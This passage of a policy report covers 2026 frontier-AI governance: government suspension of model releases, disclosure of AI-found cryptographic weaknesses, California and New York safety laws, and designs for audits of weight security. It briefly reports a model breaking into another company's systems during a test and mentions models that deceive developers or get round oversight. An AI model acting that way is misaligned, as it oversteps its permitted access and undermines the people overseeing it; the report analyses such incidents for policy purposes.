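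The directive also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

Anthropic and OpenAI took a very different approach to a more far-reaching discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings.

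The weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

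Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in production. A developer could make it a rule to publish the method of an attack when no working system depends on the broken part, and otherwise to withhold it until users have had time to switch.

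Telling the government first did not prevent confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, trace a week of mixed messages:

- On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.
- On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies supported it.
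- The same day, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Anyone who saw only the first two announcements could reasonably have wondered why the government wanted people to adopt standards that an AI had just attacked. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed receiving a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. The two AI companies did not name any algorithm. A joint statement on the first day that plainly identified the safe standards would have given attackers little help and spared the public several days of guessing.

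Most organisations still received little practical detail. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA aimed its guidance primarily at the most sensitive government networks and their contractors. Delay is also risky for other organisations, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a method.

The companies had advantages in December that Anthropic lacked in June. The models were unreleased, so no customer could lose access, and a replacement for the weak cryptography already existed. The companies also told the government about the finding themselves, whereas officials learned of the Fable jailbreak through Amazon's report. The December case therefore supports early disclosure, but it doesn't prove that better relations would have kept Fable online.

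Telling one government first is risky because the NSA could use a weakness for spying before other countries have repaired their systems. The joint statement mentions no disclosure to any other government, though British cybersecurity officials had confirmed by 3 December that the discovery was real. A policy should name the allied agencies and standards bodies that will be told next and set a deadline for telling them. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. The companies could give the dates to an auditor in confidence.

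### Who should be able to block a release

The framework is officially voluntary, but critics from different political camps doubt that it is voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion. Kessler gave this view some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

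Officials can adapt a voluntary system quickly, and companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator. Kessler told lawmakers that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. But if refusal can lead to a worldwide shutdown, developers have the burdens of a licensing system without its protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, a former senior export-control official, called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

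The dispute with Anthropic also raised suspicions of favouritism. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this caused the June directive. A law requiring officials to test comparable models by the same standard would make favouritism easier to detect and harder to carry out.

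A formal licensing system would need an act of Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing a permit requirement without plausible statutory backing. A good statute could let the government issue an emergency order immediately, then require it to give written reasons, let the developer respond, and have a judge review the order within 14 days. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend Fable's suspension by 26 June. The law should also require the narrowest restriction that addresses the danger. Judges can review classified evidence in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify skipping review.

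Two bills before Congress would improve the information available for such decisions. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. These measures would help Congress learn about a case like Fable's sooner, but a power to block releases needs separate rules.

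#### Secret or public thresholds

The case for a secret threshold is that a developer who knows the exact tests could train a model to score just below it. Published tests might also reveal which attacks worry the government most. OpenAI's public Critical threshold avoids this problem by using general language, but that leaves the company a lot of discretion.

Keeping a review framework secret does the most harm to developers who haven't been shown it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its framework. A small company could spend months preparing a release without knowing that the NSA would consider its model covered. This matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights after publishing them.

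Tech Policy Press proposes a sensible compromise, in which officials would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, above which developers should expect a review. The threshold would have to change as training becomes more efficient, and the government could set it low enough to catch some harmless models. Officials should also publish a deadline for their decisions to limit delays to those models.

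#### National control or allied access

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the Fable case showed allies how quickly Washington could cut them off. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to request documents and evaluate general-purpose models. RUSI is concerned that the United States examines models first, using criteria outsiders can't see, but it doesn't object to government access as such.

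The United States has some reason to keep early access narrow. Each additional government adds staff and systems that a spy could target, and American officials have less control over how an ally uses a hacking model. Those concerns justify vetting and secure testing sites, but they don't justify treating a British government tester like a Russian intelligence officer. Taken literally, the June directive barred both, so it would have stopped AISI's foreign staff from retesting the safeguards that AISI had helped to test before launch.

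Shared software also makes a purely national approach less effective. If a maintainer in Germany can't use the best model to find a flaw, American companies that run the same program remain exposed. The intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recognised the common danger on 22 June, when it put the timeline for AI-powered attacks at months, not years, in a warning quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Fable was still offline in all five countries that day.

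Allies are already looking for alternatives to American models. RUSI points to a planned British frontier model from a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK, a European package on technological sovereignty, and Singapore's use of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen. There were other reasons for these projects too, and none is likely to replace the strongest American models soon. But when customers move to an open-weight model, American developers can no longer monitor their use.

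It is still unclear how far the new American framework limits testing by allied governments. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework's secrecy leaves unresolved whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. A developer should ask for a written answer before it promises AISI early access. It could then schedule British and American tests at the same time, which would shorten the delay before release.

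### What a developer should prepare

The simplest preparation is for a developer to keep two executives on call who have authority to restrict a model, along with a technical lead and a lawyer. It should exchange names with each relevant agency and log every call. This can avoid disputes like the one over the calls of 12 June. An official familiar with those calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Levi and colleagues also advise developers to consider security clearances, since officials may be unable to show classified evidence to anyone without one.

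The developer should also be able to restrict part of a service. Anthropic's classifiers already passed some cyber requests to Opus 4.8. An emergency setting that sent all of them there would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable available for other work. Officials might have rejected this setting in June, but a tested option is easier to accept than one engineers have to invent in 90 minutes. Separate switches for each model, customer, country and cloud platform would give officials and the developer more choices.

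Developers could prepare for such an order by asking organisations with access to the most restricted models to keep their own records of which staff are eligible under export rules. With such records, Anthropic might have been able to seek permission to keep Mythos running for some American defenders from the first night. Checking every user's nationality would be less proportionate, because a developer would have to collect passports from millions of people, and risk a breach, for an order that may never come. Even an existing identity check may not help, because a driving licence doesn't establish citizenship.

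Customers also need a plan for losing access to a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to find every tool that calls a frontier model, including those that switch automatically to the newest version. They should choose a substitute, check that contracts and data rules allow it, and record when they switch. For example, the security firm testing the water utility could agree with its client in advance on a backup model. Otherwise it might have to stop partway through a test, after confirming a flaw but before a repair is ready.

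Agents make a sudden shutdown more dangerous. If a developer cuts off a model while an agent is replacing software on a hospital server, the server may stop working. The shutdown plan should let agents use a safer model to finish or reverse a critical step, if the shutdown order allows it. The developer should rehearse the shutdown at least once before each major release, measuring how long it takes to cut off all access to the model and how many customers' systems fail.

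## Checking whether a developer keeps its commitments

To check a promise, a reader first has to work out exactly what the developer promised. For each sentence in the commitment, it helps to ask who must act, what they must do, by when, how anyone will measure it, and who may waive it.

The table applies the questions to three typical sentences from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026.

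| | Staff access | Weight security | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's words | "Interface access to model parameters is limited to authorized personnel" | "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" | "Internal monitoring for anomalous activity is used for early identification of potential risks" |
| Who must act | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
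| What they must do | Keep everyone else out | Encrypt copies in storage and on the network | Look for unusual behaviour inside the company |
| By when | No date; current practice | No date; current practice | No date; current practice |
| Measured how | "Regular review", with no interval | Outside tests and certificates, with no stated pass mark | No measure |
| Who may waive it | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

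All three sentences are in the passive voice and name no person or team as responsible. "Authorized" is also circular, because the access sentence would be true whether OpenAI authorised 30 people or 3,000. The sentence on weights is the easiest to check, since an auditor can inspect the encryption, but it doesn't cover the copy in memory while the model runs. One automated check a week would satisfy the sentence on monitoring.

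Qualifying words also matter, because nobody can show that a developer broke a promise that it "may" do something. OpenAI writes that the granting of interface access "may be monitored and logged", although it lists detailed logging among its controls on the weights themselves. It also says it "may" ask outside experts for input.

A stricter commitment on access could read: "The head of security approves each account that can reach an unreleased model's parameters, reviews the full list every 30 days and reports the number of accounts to the board. Only the chief executive may grant an exception, in writing, for up to seven days." An auditor could check every part using the account list and the approval records.

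### What the law now requires

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders. But the law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could therefore comply by promising and delivering SL2 on RAND's scale, but would break the law if it promised SL4 and delivered SL3.

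This gives developers a reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California makes in starting to implement the law. One contributor to the report now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is itself a violation, so California could try treating a security chapter without named roles, intervals or measures as incomplete.

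New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but has a shorter reporting deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

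The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

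| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Providers of the models covered |
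| Security duty | Publish and follow practices that protect unreleased weights | Same | Adequate protection; signatories define the attackers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Stolen weights | Reportable only if the theft causes death or bodily injury | Same | Reportable within 5 days under the Code if the breach is serious |
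| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a smaller role for the new office | European Commission |

Both state laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest gap is in the row on stolen weights. If a foreign state copied a model's weights and used them only for spying, the developer would probably have no duty under either state law to report the theft. A report made only after someone was hurt would come too late to help potential victims prepare. A developer can close this gap by promising in its own policy to tell CAISI about any confirmed theft within a few days, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

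The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which could give developers a reason to investigate slowly. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but later reduced them to near California's level. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $300 million.

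#### The first enforcement actions

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but not one that simply breaks into another company's systems during a test.

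California served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of an ongoing investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 15 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Because a company's published promises could become evidence in such a case, developers should ask the engineers who run a control to check every sentence that describes it.

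### How OpenAI maps its policy to these laws

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to serve as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the longer document the EU Code requires. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the responsible company in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. Someone checking OpenAI therefore has to read both and note where they differ.

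Comparing the governance framework with the legal texts reveals several gaps.

| Legal text | OpenAI's version | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | Covers internal deployment "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight | Could leave out other dangers from internal use |
| SB 53 counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Mentions more than 50 deaths | Omits serious injuries, though OpenAI's definition isn't exhaustive |
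| EU Code asks signatories to define the attackers they aim to stop | Lists controls, including some against insiders, but doesn't say how strong an attacker they should stop | The full version may do so, but the public can't check |
| EU Code asks for at least one risk tier the model hasn't reached | Has three cyber tiers | Astra appears to have reached the third |

The last gap opened after OpenAI published the framework. The third cyber tier is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September. The May version has no fourth tier, so it no longer seems to meet this part of the Code for Astra. OpenAI could fix this by defining what an even more dangerous model could do, which would also help with the next release.

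For security, OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a recognised system for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II audit examines whether the company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful evidence of good routine practice, but they don't establish whether a criminal syndicate or a state could steal the model weights.

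OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the updates, and a board committee receives the material ones "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't say that the committee must approve them. OpenAI also promises to make a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU Code, but it doesn't promise to publish the plan or disclose the failure.

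### The White House Accord's deadlines

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that each company promised to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They must also announce by then how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

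The accord answers two of the five questions well by naming the companies and the dates, but it is weaker on measurement. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without agreed criteria. Since the accord is voluntary, a company can waive its own obligations.

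The most useful first step would be for each company to publish its auditor's name, the questions the auditor will answer and the date of the first report. The accord's terms, as Mascellino describes them, don't specifically mention protecting weights from theft. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls under the accord without examining weight security, unless the company adds it to the contract.

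### What studies of compliance have found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) is the most direct study of whether companies keep such promises. They wrote a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledge and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

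Companies scored far worse on weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero because they had disclosed nothing that counted, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The study measured public evidence, so a company that protected its weights with excellent security but published nothing would still score zero. But the companies had made a public promise, and two years later most had given the public no way to tell whether they had kept it.

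The pledge's terms made checking harder. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful than anything released by mid-2023. The companies also intended the pledge to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company could now argue that SB 53 or the EU AI Act has replaced it. To avoid this, drafters should give each commitment an end date or name the law that would replace it.

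METR later found that 11 of 12 safety policies covered weight security, which doesn't contradict the 17% from Wang and colleagues. METR checked whether a policy addressed the subject, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done, and the two reviews covered different groups of companies. In the newest index, from summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks at five large developers but still criticised the lack of genuinely independent audits. Companies have become better at writing policies, but there is much less evidence on whether they follow them.

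An index that rewards disclosure might also give a company more credit for publishing a long description of old controls than for quietly building a better one. It could reduce this problem by giving most of its points for outside tests, with credit for companies that let an independent reviewer confirm a result they can't publish.

### What has to stay secret

Developers must keep some security details secret, because knowing which servers hold the weights, which alerts staff ignore or which flaws remain unfixed would help a thief. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full version for five years, so the state could later examine whether the developer had used a redaction to hide a danger or something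 embarrassing.

Public evidence can more easily prove that a developer broke a commitment than that it kept one, because a single email can show that staff skipped a required approval, but no published document can show that nobody ever did. Dates and totals are therefore more useful than general assurances. A developer can publish how many people had access to the weights at the end of each quarter, when outsiders last tried to steal them, and how many serious findings are more than 90 days old, all without showing a thief where to start.

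Employees can often see things about a developer's conduct that the public can't. Under SB 53, staff who assess or manage critical safety risks can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each one. These protections cover only some jobs, so an engineer who notices missing logs may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A company could extend the same protections to everyone who works on security, including contractors.

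From 1 January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports it has reviewed. The summaries will combine reports and keep them anonymous, so readers may learn that incidents are increasing but not which companies had them. A low count will also be hard to interpret, since the law doesn't require companies to report most thefts and break-ins.

### Letting auditors in without creating a leak

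Outside checking requires access, and each new person with access gives a thief another possible way in. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's platform in April showed how this can happen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied the problem through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which doesn't invalidate the work, but Google is a developer with its own interest in how outsiders get access.

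They distinguish three depths of access. The example questions and leaks in the table are illustrations.

| Access | What the outsider can see | A question it can answer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to prompts | Do the filters stop a known jailbreak? | A login or a working jailbreak |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal calculations | Does a classifier that reads those calculations notice harmful work? | Details that help a rival rebuild the model's abilities |
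| White-box | Weights, design, training data and internal documents | How easily could a thief retrain the model to stop refusing? | The model itself |

Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, from theft to access that continues after the work has ended. Their proposed controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. They also assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Including evaluators matters because a developer with strong defences can still lose secrets through an evaluator's poorly protected laptop.

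An evaluator tests what the model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company does what it promised. An auditor can check the security of model weights without seeing them. The developer can put a dummy file of the same size in the same storage, behind the same protections, and let the auditor's specialists try to steal it. If they succeed, they have shown that the protections can be beaten, without taking anything valuable.

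An audit of this kind could run as follows:

1. The board's independent committee chooses the auditor and agrees the questions, so that the security team doesn't select its own examiner.
2. The auditor works on the developer's premises, on computers that can't send files out.
3. Each auditor gets a named account that expires automatically, and the developer logs everything the account does.
4. The auditor picks the samples and the timing of the attempted theft. Only a few executives know the date.
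5. The developer may ask to remove details that would help an attacker, but it can't change the conclusions. The auditor publishes a statement on whether anything removed would alter a reader's view.
6. The developer closes the accounts, and someone outside the audit team confirms that they no longer work.

The auditor should choose samples large enough to find occasional failures. If 2% of requests for access to the weights skipped the second person's approval, an auditor who checked 50 requests at random would miss every such case about 36% of the time. Checking 150 would reduce that to about 5%. If the developer picked the 150 requests, the result would prove very little.

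Developers sometimes object that audits take time from scarce security staff and that few outsiders have the skills to do them. Both points are fair, particularly for a company that several governments and customers want to examine at once. One thorough yearly audit that all of them accept would take less time than ten shallow questionnaires. But a company can release several stronger models between audits, so a major new model or a serious incident should trigger a shorter review of the controls it affects.

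### A checklist for judging a commitment

A change to a threshold or standard shortly before a release is an especially important warning sign. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a developer on that schedule could change a threshold on the day of the warning and explain the change after the release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in the same month it first applied the standard.

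Such a change can be an honest correction, since testing a new model may show that an old definition makes no sense. The developer can demonstrate this by publishing the change before the release and reporting the model's results under both versions. If the model would have failed the old version, readers can judge the reasons for the change.

| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
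| Thresholds | Dated versions, with the model's results under the old and new wording | A late change, or reasons that appear only after release |
| Customer access | Numbers approved, refused and removed; a list of exceptions | Exceptions for large customers with no named approver |
| Blocking misuse | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on the same test set | Only one of the two figures |
| Weight security | The attacker the defences should stop; date and result of the last attempted theft | Certificates in place of a break-in test |
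| Monitoring | Share of internal and customer traffic covered; time from alert to action | "May be monitored", or no figure for internal tests |
| Privacy | Number of times staff opened customers' content, and why | No log of who opened it |
| Incidents | Dates of discovery, notice to victims and publication | Journalists or victims disclose it first |
| Audit | Auditor's questions, samples, payment and any access the developer refused | The auditor saw only documents that the developer chose |
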